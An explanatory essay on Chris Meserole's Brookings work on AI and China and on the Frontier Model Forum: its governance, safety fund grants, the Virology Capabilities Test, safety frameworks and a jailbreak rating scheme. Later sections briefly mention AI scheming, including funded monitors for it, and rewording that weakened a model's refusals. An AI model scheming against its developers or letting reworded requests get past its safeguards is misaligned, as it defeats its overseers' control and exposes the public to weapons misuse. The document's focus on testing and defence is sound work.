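# Chris Meserole and industry self-governance at the Frontier Model Forum

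## Meserole's Brookings work on AI, security and China, 2018 to 2023

Chris Meserole is a researcher of technology and security policy. In October 2023 he became the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum updates*, 2023), a nonprofit through which six large AI developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) work together on the safety and security of their most advanced models. The Forum's membership rules define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so several companies can have one at the same time. Industry self-governance means rules and practices that companies set for themselves and follow voluntarily. From the start, people disagreed about how far it could go. In July 2023, the month the Forum began, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues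 called self-regulation an important first step in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), but thought that governments would have to help set standards and make companies comply.

Meserole did not start out in AI. His January 2021 CV lists a Harvard degree, two theology degrees from Yale and a 2017 doctorate from the University of Maryland, with research interests from counterterrorism to interpretable machine learning. He joined the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as a pre-doctoral fellow in 2015 and became a fellow in its Foreign Policy program in 2017. Brookings started its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative in 2018. Meserole was its deputy director from 2019 to 2020 and then its director of research and policy. He became director of the whole Initiative sometime between September 2022 and July 2023. *Succeeding in the AI Competition with China* (Brandt,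 Kreps and colleagues, 2022), a brief he co-wrote, still listed him as director of research that September, and *The geopolitics of generative AI* (2023), the transcript of a Brookings webinar on July 19, 2023, lists him as director.

### The security dilemma

Meserole's first substantial piece on AI and China, *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018), appeared in November 2018 on Lawfare, a national security site. It examines an old puzzle in international relations about how two countries can end up at war even though neither wants it. A country that is unsure of its rival's intentions and capabilities has good reason to arm. The rival can't tell whether this is precaution or aggression, so it arms as well, and both countries become less safe even though each is acting defensively.

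Meserole argued that new military technology makes this worse by adding uncertainty, sometimes about how an enemy will use it and sometimes about how powerful it will become. He argued that AI creates both kinds of uncertainty at once. In the 1930s every major power understood the general capabilities of radar, aircraft and mechanized artillery, but did not know what these technologies would do in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. Early in the Cold War, the Americans and Soviets worried about how powerful nuclear missiles would become.

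On use, he argued that armies build AI into tanks, submarines, command centers and supply systems rather than using it as a weapon in itself, so the list of possible surprises is very long. He thought the answers were only partly important, because a strategist who has to ask whether a rival will find some unexpected use for AI already has a reason to arm. On power, he reasoned that AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, which had each improved at a fairly regular exponential pace, so forecasts are decent in the short run and poor in the long run. He thought jumps might come from quantum computers or from neuromorphic chips, which imitate the structure of the brain. This prediction has held up worst, since the big advances of the next few years came from language models running on conventional chips. His wrong guess does lend some support to his claim that nobody could forecast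 where a jump would come from.

Meserole thought that war games and public demonstrations of new weapons could reduce the uncertainty about use. Future capabilities were harder, because companies rather than armies develop most AI and they depend on a global supply chain. He considered three policies for the United States and China:

- **Full cooperation** would mean open trade in commercial AI, with joint organizations to monitor military uses. He called this a non-starter, because neither country trusted the other enough to depend on its technology.
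- **Full competition** would mean strict export controls and separate industries. Neither country could afford it, and it would also make the dilemma worse: markets reveal something about what each side can build, so ending the trade would leave both guessing.
- **Partial cooperation and competition** would mean controls on selected hardware and software, plus bilateral channels for sharing information about the technologies affected.

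He chose the last as the "least worst option" and suggested trading fairly freely in AI applications while restricting the hardware needed to produce them. He admitted that this could prove too clever to work if governments picked the controls ad hoc. He said much less about how Beijing would interpret them. In a security dilemma, a rival might see even a defensive measure, such as a ban on advanced hardware, as hostile.

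### Digital authoritarianism and its critics

In *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, Polyakova and Meserole (2019) defined digital authoritarianism as authoritarian regimes' use of digital information technology to "surveil, repress, and manipulate domestic and foreign populations", and described two versions of it.

China's version is expensive and technical. The state filters the web through the Great Firewall, and more than sixty agencies oversee what people do online. Offline, it began a camera program called SkyNet in 2005, and the program's successor, Sharp Eyes, aimed to cover all public spaces by 2020. The harshest use was in Xinjiang, where police checkpoints had iris scanners, officers collected DNA from Uighurs, and all vehicles had to carry satellite trackers. Polyakova and Meserole called the Sharp Eyes goal far-fetched and thought a single national "social credit" score was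 still mostly an aspiration.

Russia's version is cheaper and relies more on law and intimidation. Internet providers must install equipment, known as SORM, that copies all traffic to the security service. The limits of this approach became clear in April 2018, when the government tried and failed to block the messaging app Telegram. The regulator blocked at least 18 million internet addresses, disrupting banks and transport. Polyakova and Meserole still thought the Russian model might be easier for other countries to adopt in the long run, because many more countries have means comparable to Russia's than to China's.

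As evidence of Chinese exports, they reported that at least 18 countries used Chinese surveillance systems and at least 36 governments had held Chinese-led trainings on "new media" or "information management". They also described how Ethiopia's security services used equipment from the Chinese company ZTE to monitor opposition activists and journalists, and how 4,300 cameras in Ecuador fed footage to the intelligence services. These two cases are stronger evidence than the counts, which show only that a country bought a system or attended a seminar, not what it did afterwards. For Russia, they cited SORM-type systems in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan, and disinformation campaigns abroad.

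Polyakova and Meserole wanted the United States and Europe to consider wider export controls on the advanced processors and sensors that China could not yet make. They wanted heavy sanctions on firms that supplied digital authoritarians, including American and European ones. They also thought sanctions would not be enough unless democracies offered a form of digital surveillance that improved security while protecting civil liberties.

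In February 2020 two political scientists, writing for War on the Rocks, disputed the thesis that China was exporting its system. One of them, Weiss (2020), argued in *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism* that demand for the technology and how governments use it depend more on local politics than on Chinese grand strategy. She doubted that foreign officials learned much at Chinese trainings. She also read Ecuador differently. The government that took office there in 2017 began investigating abuses of the Chinese system, and she took this as a sign that voters can undo such things. Her sharpest point was that learning what the technology does requires asking how repressive its adopters would have been without it and comparing them with countries that considered it and declined, a comparison Polyakova and Meserole did not make.

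In *When it Comes to Digital Authoritarianism, China is a Challenge*, Feldstein (2020) called their definition, which he quoted without naming them, a sensible starting point. But he found that China had outsized influence only in surveillance technology, and none that he could discern in internet shutdowns. Of the 176 countries he surveyed, at least 75 used AI surveillance, and Chinese firms appeared to be the main suppliers in 24. American, French, British, German, Spanish and Israeli firms sold it too. He saw limited signs of a Chinese grand strategy, though he noted that other experts, such as Elizabeth Economy, disagreed. He also acknowledged that many of the 24 could not have got advanced systems without China. In a Brookings paper, *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, Greitens (2020) listed conditions in the buying countries among the causes of these exports,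 along with China's geopolitical interests and the market power of its companies.

Neither Polyakova nor Meserole seems to have replied in print. They and their critics disagree less than it appears, since the two had also written that illiberal regimes sought out Chinese systems, and the sanctions they proposed would have hit Western suppliers too. The remaining dispute is about Beijing's intent. Polyakova and Meserole believed that it pushed the technology abroad partly for strategic leverage, whereas Feldstein thought it acted opportunistically. The critics have the stronger case here, because sales figures and case studies can't establish what Beijing meant to achieve.

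### Chips and competition

Meserole continued with this theme in July 2020, when he testified to the US Commission on International Religious Freedom. His statement to the *USCIRF Virtual Hearing on Technological Surveillance of Religion in China* (2020) explained how phones, cameras and software let the Chinese state watch private worship that it could once barely see. Police used software that guessed from video whether a person belonged to a religious minority, though Meserole thought it was probably inaccurate. His most specific proposal was for the United States to work with the Netherlands and Japan to block sales to China of photolithography machines, which print circuits onto advanced chips. This proposal applied the 2018 rule about hardware, but to hinder repression rather than to keep an arms race small.

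By 2022 the work was framed around competition, with Brandt and colleagues warning that China threatened to outpace the United States and its allies in AI research and standards-setting. They recommended spending on technical education, privacy-preserving AI and new kinds of chips. They backed export controls tailored to advanced military technology but warned that a purely defensive policy would cost American firms sales. They also wanted more public money for AI safety research, which they described as underfunded and often dependent on private philanthropy, and wanted Chinese researchers involved in it. Because there were five authors, it is impossible to say which of these ideas were Meserole's, but the mix of restriction and contact is close to what he had recommended in 2018.

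### The dialogue with Tsinghua

Meserole also helped build the kind of bilateral channel he had written about. In October 2019, Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing held the first round of a "Track II" dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) on AI and national security. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for it. In Brookings' webinar transcript *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the moderator introduces Meserole as one of the key drivers behind the project.

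Meserole gave two reasons for starting it. Talk of an AI arms race was growing in both capitals while trust was low and communication limited, so each side could easily misread the other. He also believed that norms against nuclear proliferation had begun between two powers and then spread, and he hoped AI norms might do the same.

He said the teams published nothing for the first few years and made time for dinners and side conversations. They played out scenarios in which an accident could have been either country's fault. The exercise he rated highest was having each side write memos, before the early rounds, on how AI systems fail. If each country thinks the other doesn't understand the dangers and so will skip safeguards, each has a reason to do the same. He thought the memos undercut that argument for deploying military systems before they were ready.

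Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, from April 2024, reported that the two teams had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control of that decision in November 2024. Meserole saw this as some evidence for his theory that norms spread outward. The timing fits, but doesn't show that the presidents took the idea from the dialogue. The teams also published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024, which set the two governments' definitions side by side instead of forcing a shared one. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua was more guarded, and said that political tension had made progress difficult and somewhat limited.

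The talks continued after Meserole left Brookings, and he still took part in them. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) counted 14 rounds by June 2026. Meserole credited the "high trust" among the participants. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributed the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Both can be right, since Meserole was talking about the participants and Brookings about the US and Chinese governments.

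### Companies and regulation

Meserole wrote little in his Brookings work about what AI developers owe the public. The 2018 essay treats companies mainly as the source of the technology. In 2019 he and Polyakova proposed that democratic governments, technology companies and civil society together write a code of conduct covering social media manipulation and the use of personal data. In 2022 Brandt and colleagues suggested voluntary standards for certifying AI companies that support democratic values, with priority for products that could serve as surveillance tools. They left the drafting to civil society leaders, a group in which they included private-sector experts. Neither text specifies what would happen to a company that ignored the rules or addresses the dangers of a company's own most capable models.

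Meserole gained his practical experience of self-governance in counterterrorism. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*, he co-led a group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism for the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which large technology companies founded. He also sat on the advisory network of the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and companies to act against terrorist content online.

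Meserole discussed government regulation most fully in the July 2023 webinar. He thought Congress might pass some "low hanging fruit" measures, such as requiring political ads to disclose AI-generated images, and perhaps requiring certification that developers had tested their systems. He did not expect anything like the European Union's AI Act, and thought existing agencies would stretch their powers.

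He then made a bolder prediction based on China policy. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to keep China from training powerful models. To be consistent, he reasoned, it would next have to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, then Chinese customers' access to foreign cloud computing, and eventually the models themselves, perhaps even openly released ones. To restrict models, officials would have to define which capabilities worried them and test for those capabilities before release. The US government had historically been very averse to that kind of access, but Meserole saw no reason why it would stop before reaching that point. He did not say whether he would welcome this outcome.

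## The Forum's founding and the AI Safety Fund, 2023 to 2025

One week after that webinar, on July 26, 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. The four compete for the same customers and researchers, but they said in *Frontier Model Forum*, the announcement Google published, that they wanted to pool their technical expertise to improve safety tests and build a public library of solutions to support industry standards. In the same announcement, they invited other frontier developers to take part if they were willing to collaborate on safety (Anthropic, 2023).

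McKay noted in *Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI Establish Frontier Model Forum* that the announcement came a week after leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The timing suggests that the companies also wanted a joint body through which to carry out those commitments. Meserole's 2018 essay on the security dilemma points to another reason, though the companies didn't give it themselves. A company that can't tell how careful its rivals are being is tempted to cut its own testing short, and comparing methods reduces that uncertainty.

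Confino (2023) suggested in the Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby", formed just before lawmakers wrote the rules.

The Forum had no director for its first three months. In October it filled the post and launched a research fund on the same day, with *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. In a two-sentence statement, Meserole said that the most powerful models "hold enormous promise for society", but that realizing it would take a better understanding of how to develop and evaluate them safely. He didn't mention regulation or China. In July he had predicted that the US government would end up testing models for dangerous capabilities, and the industry body he would now run wanted to develop such tests itself.

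The Forum published its first technical paper at the same time as the appointment. The paper defined red teaming as a structured way of probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure, and collected case studies from the member companies. It was a modest start because the case studies didn't commit the companies to a standard.

### Governance and membership

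The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. According to its first tax return, which the nonprofit data site Siviq reproduces, each voting member appoints one director to the board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six directors, one from each company, none of whom has a research title. Four work in policy or public affairs, at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Microsoft sent its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon sent a director from its cloud business.

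In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board within months. According to an older version of its website, the board's members would come from across the field, including academia and civil society. The website no longer includes that sentence, and the annual report lists no such board.

The Frontier Model Forum says that it "does not engage in lobbying". US law lets a 501(c)(6) group lobby freely, so not lobbying is the Forum's own choice, which its board could presumably reverse. Its first tax return fits that claim, reporting no lobbying beyond a category for in-house spending of $2,000 or less. But the Forum's members can still lobby for themselves, and the Forum can influence policy by publishing standards that lawmakers may borrow. Calling it a lobby was wrong in the narrow sense, but Confino was right that companies would use it to help shape the rules.

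The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. It concentrates on severe threats to public safety, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks. In 2023 it also listed a fourth aim, using AI to address society's biggest challenges, but it no longer does.

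A company has to meet three criteria to join, which Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out:

- **Capability.** It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- **A safety record.** It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose public safety and societal risks, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must also show that it supports outside safety research and that its internal reviews can delay or suspend a model's deployment.
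- **Willingness to contribute.** It must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and support its safety work financially for at least three years.

These conditions apply mostly to admission. The Forum can turn down a company that publishes no risk guidelines, but its published rules include no penalty for a member that weakens its safeguards and no procedure for expelling one. Each member must have a safety review capable of stopping a release, but the member decides whether the review does so, and the Forum can't order it to hold back a model.

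Harrison Dupré's main objection, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, published by Futurism in July 2023, was that for-profit companies have a financial incentive to keep producing AI products, and that without fines, sanctions or prosecutions behind its rules the Forum was "mostly symbolic". She also noted that Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were missing. Meta joined in May 2024 along with Amazon, according to the Frontier Model Forum, while xAI is not among the six members. The published rules do not address her objection about enforcement. Her point about incentives is harder to judge, because the founding companies helped pay for a test that made their own models look alarming.

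### A small organization

The Forum runs on membership fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024, which ended in June 2024, and $3 million in fiscal 2025. The Forum doesn't publish what each member pays, but both figures would fit a fee of $500,000 per member, with four members paying in the first year and six in the second.

According to its tax return for the first of those years, the Forum spent about $1.03 million, including $402,000 on pay and benefits, $202,000 on legal fees and $165,000 on advertising, and kept almost half its income. It paid out no grants that year, and Meserole had no staff until March 2024. Programs accounted for between 55 and 61 percent of spending in each of the two fiscal years.

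With a budget of this size, the Forum depends on its members' staff for most of its technical knowledge. This is partly intentional, since the companies know things about their models that outsiders don't. But it also makes it hard for the Forum to check what the companies tell it, and checking isn't part of its mandate.

### The AI Safety Fund's money

The AI Safety Fund had its own budget, several times larger than the Forum's. Its donors were the four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (later announcements name his organization, Schmidt Sciences) and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum put the total at more than $10 million in 2023 and at $12 million in its annual report. It described the fund as one way the companies were keeping their pledge to the White House to help outsiders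 find and report vulnerabilities.

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy, administered the fund and made the first grants in 2024. It approached researchers directly instead of holding an open competition. The round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behavior by AI systems. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* included a requirement that projects study versions of models already in deployment. This excluded models that companies had built but not yet released, for which a warning would be most useful.

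An open competition followed in late 2024. In one call, on cybersecurity, the AI Safety Fund (2024) asked for "uplift studies", which compare people working alone with people helped by an AI system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 winners from over 100 proposals, who shared about $5.2 million. Apollo Research received money to build monitors for scheming, which is when an AI agent covertly pursues its own goals. Morgan State University is comparing how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and the California Institute of Technology is working on detecting proteins designed to mimic dangerous ones.

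The two rounds total about $9.2 million, but Meserole wrote in his letter introducing the annual report that the Forum had allocated "more than $10m" through its partnership with the fund. The Forum gives no breakdown that would explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is a laboratory study that the Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* in June 2025 and is funding with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. The study compares novices attempting a multi-step biology procedure with an AI model's help to novices using only the internet. The annual report does mention "direct funding to grantees" alongside the fund, but Meserole attributed the whole sum to the partnership with the fund, so this explanation holds only if he was speaking loosely. Meridian's administrative costs and commitments from the remaining money could also be part of the explanation.

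From the start, some people in the AI safety community thought the fund was worth having but too small to matter much. They also complained that nobody could tell how much of the money came from the companies and how much from philanthropists. Two years later, the fund's total was slightly higher and the Forum still hadn't published the split. It had made 23 grants averaging about $400,000, which is enough to build a good test but very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

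They also complained that the Forum had said nothing about extreme risks or about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. This was a little harsh, since the October 2023 announcement did discuss testing for dangerous capabilities. The complaint about extreme risks no longer holds, because the Forum has since made catastrophic misuse its main subject and has published on companies' plans for managing severe risks and on monitoring models' reasoning. The complaint about alignment still has some force. The grants on deception and scheming address alignment directly, but most of the 2025 projects concern biology, cybersecurity or ways of testing agents.

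### The Virology Capabilities Test

The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, wanted to know whether AI models could help someone troubleshoot a failed virus experiment. Earlier biology tests mostly asked for textbook facts, but much of what working virologists know isn't in textbooks. The difficulty of learning it is one of the reasons amateurs have been kept from doing dangerous work.

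SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six years. Other experts reviewed and edited every question, and neither the reviewers nor the question writers knew who the others were. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image, such as a photograph of cells under a microscope. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to try next.

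To set a human baseline, SecureBio tested virologists on questions in the areas they considered their strengths, and the virologists averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and beat 94 percent of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already surpassed the median expert in February 2024, before the fund made its first grants.

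Later models have scored higher. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public tracker, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48 percent. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 percent and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done that.

| Who took the test | Score | Share of virologists outperformed |
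|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | not given |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | 100% |

The low human score looks odd for a test that virologists wrote. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer represents the consensus of several experts, which a single expert often misses but a model trained on the whole field's writing is good at finding. The test therefore measures agreement with a panel, which is close to good laboratory advice but not the same. SecureBio also found a few questions on which several models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and asked how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. It has since revised the test, which has had 279 questions since July 2026, according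 to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Experts score 21.1 percent on the text-only part of the new version.

A high score doesn't prove that a model could help an amateur make a weapon. SecureBio left out the most hazardous material, and virologists use the remaining methods every day for legitimate research. An amateur would also have to get far enough into an experiment to have a useful question to ask. SecureBio replied that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take a beginner to that point. The Forum's laboratory study was meant to examine the gap between answering questions about an experiment and carrying one out.

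The test has done well as shared infrastructure. Epoch AI, a research group, found that it was the only one of three common public tests of biological risk that models had not largely maxed out. TakeoverBench quotes Anthropic's description of it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", and Anthropic was still using it in June 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026). Reflection AI, which isn't a Forum member, also uses it.

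The fund paid for the measurement, but each company decides for itself what score would make it act. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) argued that developers should already be keeping expert-level virology help from unvetted users. It also warned that some companies were setting their thresholds for concern so high that a virologist would count as harmless.

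### Who chooses the grants now

On May 12, 2025, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing after 28 years. It blamed a financial crisis caused by a decline in upcoming work and poor funding conditions for US nonprofits. The Forum, which dates the announcement to June, took over the AI Safety Fund. In a notice, the fund presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage.

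Having people close to the developers manage the AI Safety Fund has some advantages, because they know which tests the developers lack and would use. But the fund exists to support independent evaluation of those developers' models. Meridian, an outside organization, used to run the process with an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers, so the companies had a say but weren't in charge. Now the Forum manages the fund, and its board consists entirely of company representatives. When the Forum announced the 2025 grants, it described "a rigorous review process" but didn't mention the committee or name the reviewers.

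There is no sign so far that the members have steered money away from awkward research. The 2025 winners include Apollo Research and FAR.AI, whose projects look for ways that AI systems deceive people or fail under attack. SecureBio, which also won a second grant, reported after testing GPT-5.5 that rewording a request could sometimes weaken the model's refusals. But applications for the 2025 round closed that January, according to an earlier version of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, so everyone applied while Meridian was running the fund.

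How the Forum spends the leftover money will be a better test. If the fund is worth $12 million, up to $2.8 million could remain, minus whatever the Forum has already committed or spent on administration. The Forum plans to use it for "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent bottlenecks, so the Forum will decide what counts as a bottleneck. It could easily name the people who pick the projects and say which of them work for member companies.

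## Common safety practices for frontier models, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Fund pays outsiders to build tests, and the Forum writes guidance on what companies should do with the results. In his December 2025 *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, Meserole wrote that the Forum had "played a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". A frontier AI framework is a company's written plan for identifying severe risks from its models, testing for them, and deciding what safeguards each level of capability requires.

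The Frontier Model Forum's member companies, rather than the Forum itself, pioneered frontier AI safety frameworks. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) dates the idea to late 2023, around when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and METR, a research organization that tests AI models, published a primer. The Forum's *Publications* page lists nothing on frameworks before November 2024, six months after companies at the AI summit in Seoul had promised governments that they would write them. The Forum compared its members' frameworks, gave the parts common names, and recorded where the companies agreed. Outsiders needed this because each company used its own vocabulary.

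### How a framework works

A company's framework starts by naming the risks it covers. It covers only a few extreme risks, because the company's ordinary policies handle most problems with AI. The Frontier Model Forum looks for risks with four features. First, the model must add danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, allow. Second, the result must be severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage. Third, there must be a credible path to that harm, even if an unlikely one. Fourth, the harm must be of a kind that could happen almost at once or be impossible to undo.

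Analysts may look for such risks by imagining a catastrophe and working back to the steps where a model could help, or by starting with the model's abilities and working forward. The Forum sees growing agreement on three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act against their developers' intentions or automate AI research. Every member's framework covers at least two of these areas.

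The company then sets thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes as essential to any framework. A threshold could be an amount of computing power, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It could also be a probability of harm, which is what people care about but can't estimate reliably. Most companies compromise and choose a capability. If a model reaches it, the company must examine the model more closely and may need stronger safeguards. A separate standard determines whether the model, with those safeguards, is safe enough to release or train further. With this "if-then" structure, a company doesn't have to put safeguards in place against dangers that don't exist yet, or improvise a policy when they appear.

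The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) covers how companies test models for dangerous capabilities. It gives a "field-wide perspective", so it describes how a careful company might test, but not how a specific company such as Meta or Microsoft does. One method it recommends is to identify the steps that stop most would-be attackers and check whether the model helps with those steps much better than other resources would.

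If the model has crossed a threshold, the company adds safeguards and checks that they work. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run automated filters on its inputs and outputs, or limit who gets access. The Forum published a report on these measures in June 2025 and another on outside assessment that August.

Outside assessment is the weakest step, so a company can set the threshold, run the test and judge the result itself. The Forum acknowledges that a company's own testers can have blind spots and that outside teams bring experience from several developers, but it says only that firms use outside teams "in some cases". *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), an Oxford memo comparing company frameworks with international standards for risk management, also found that only some of the frameworks included external assessments.

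### The problem of rivals

Companies also have to decide what to compare a new model with, and the Frontier Model Forum describes two options. A company can use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023. This is clear, but it could hold back a careful company while its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Or the company can count only the risk its model adds to what is already available. The Forum warns that this invites "risk creep", in which many models each add a little danger but none adds enough to cross a threshold.

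In mid-2025, three members had clauses that let them adjust to competitors' actions. OpenAI could loosen its requirements if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable protection, provided it said so publicly, confirmed that this didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stayed more protective than the rival. Anthropic could reconsider its safeguards in similar circumstances, and promised to remain more conservative than the other developer and to push for regulation. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

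This is close to the security dilemma Meserole wrote about in 2018. Each company reserves the right to relax its safety measures if another does, and each knows that the others have reserved that right too. The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check. Sharing information would help, but a promise to match the baseline would offer little protection if the baseline fell.

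### The biosafety threshold

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) is the clearest example of the Frontier Model Forum's method. It identifies one threshold that all six members share in some form: whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources they could use. The members' versions of this threshold differ in important ways.

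| Company | Whom the model would have to help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Non-experts | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources as of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers with few resources | Not stated |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
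| Microsoft | Low-skilled attackers ("critical") or people with a science education ("high") | Tools available now, including open models |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT, so almost everything a chatbot adds counts toward its threshold. Meta's baseline includes other companies' frontier models, so a model that only matches them may add nothing. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. Companies also label risks differently. Helping a low-skilled person make a known weapon is a "high" risk at OpenAI and a "critical" one at Microsoft.

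The Forum says that no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it lists five abilities that would be strong signs that it has: reasoning about biological threats at an expert's level, helping someone acquire materials and equipment, helping with design and formulation, helping with release, and carrying out biological research autonomously. In each case, the model has to do significantly better than other available resources.

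Different tests suit different abilities. Benchmarks and sample laboratory tasks can show whether a model can do research by itself. Biosafety experts can probe its ideas. Uplift studies are better at showing whether a beginner could use its advice. The Virology Capabilities Test provides evidence about troubleshooting but, by the Forum's reasoning, even GPT-5.5's result on it is not conclusive.

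The Forum says it remains unclear how much would be enough. Two companies could therefore follow the brief, get identical results, and reach opposite conclusions.

The Forum wants companies to use the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, because information alone doesn't give anybody a laboratory or dangerous materials. This is scientifically sensible, but it leaves each company to make the hard decision of whether to hold back a model that crosses the threshold.

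### Cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) applied the whole method to a single kind of risk for the first time. It found two common thresholds. One is reached when a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other when a system can carry out an entire attack without human help.

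The members agree less on cyber threats than on biology. Google DeepMind's threshold is broad, covering help with high-impact attacks. OpenAI's top threshold is much more specific, and includes a model that finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved. Meta also counts widespread economic damage from scams. The Forum points out that the frameworks generally don't discuss how expert, well-resourced hacking groups might use the models, even though such groups could do the most harm.

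Cybersecurity tests have problems too. In "capture the flag" exercises, an AI agent solves security puzzles in a closed environment, but the testers tell it what to look for, and it may have seen published solutions in training. Simulated networks are more realistic but often have no defenders. Companies also give their models different tools during testing, which makes scores hard to compare. The Forum listed nine public benchmarks that its members had cited, and no benchmark was cited by more than three members. The list is incomplete, but it suggests that cybersecurity does not yet have a benchmark as widely used as the Virology Capabilities Test.

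Safeguards are harder to design for cybersecurity than for biology because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. Someone who finds a flaw may make the same request to a model whether they want to fix it or exploit it. Refusal training changes a model's responses but leaves the ability in place, and methods for removing the knowledge are still experimental. Some developers have therefore begun checking who users are and giving vetted defenders more access than the public. The Forum notes that small organizations may not be able to meet the requirements and could lose access to useful tools. It doesn't recommend any particular combination of safeguards.

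### Rating jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a reproducible way of getting a model to provide something its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks give an attacker almost nothing useful and others are dangerous, but companies had no common way to tell them apart. In autumn 2026 the Forum released version 1.0 of a rating method, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. On November 10, Ferreira (2026) compared it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*.

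Assessors score a jailbreak in four categories and combine the scores:

- Capability gain is how much more a person can do with the jailbreak than without it.
- Capability scope is how wide a range of restricted abilities it unlocks.
- Ease of deployment is how readily someone can put it to use.
- Ease of discovery is how easily someone could find it in the first place.

The ratings are meant to let companies fix the worst problems first and compare findings. Their quality is still uncertain, and the Forum says it will keep testing whether different assessors give similar scores and whether the scores track real differences in risk. It is taking public comments until December 21, 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied supportive statements for the announcement, but Meta did not.

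In mid-2026, Anthropic had already published an early draft of its own severity framework, which it was developing with partners in Project Glasswing, its program for securing software. As with frontier AI frameworks, a member started the work before the Forum published a common version.

### Reading a model's reasoning

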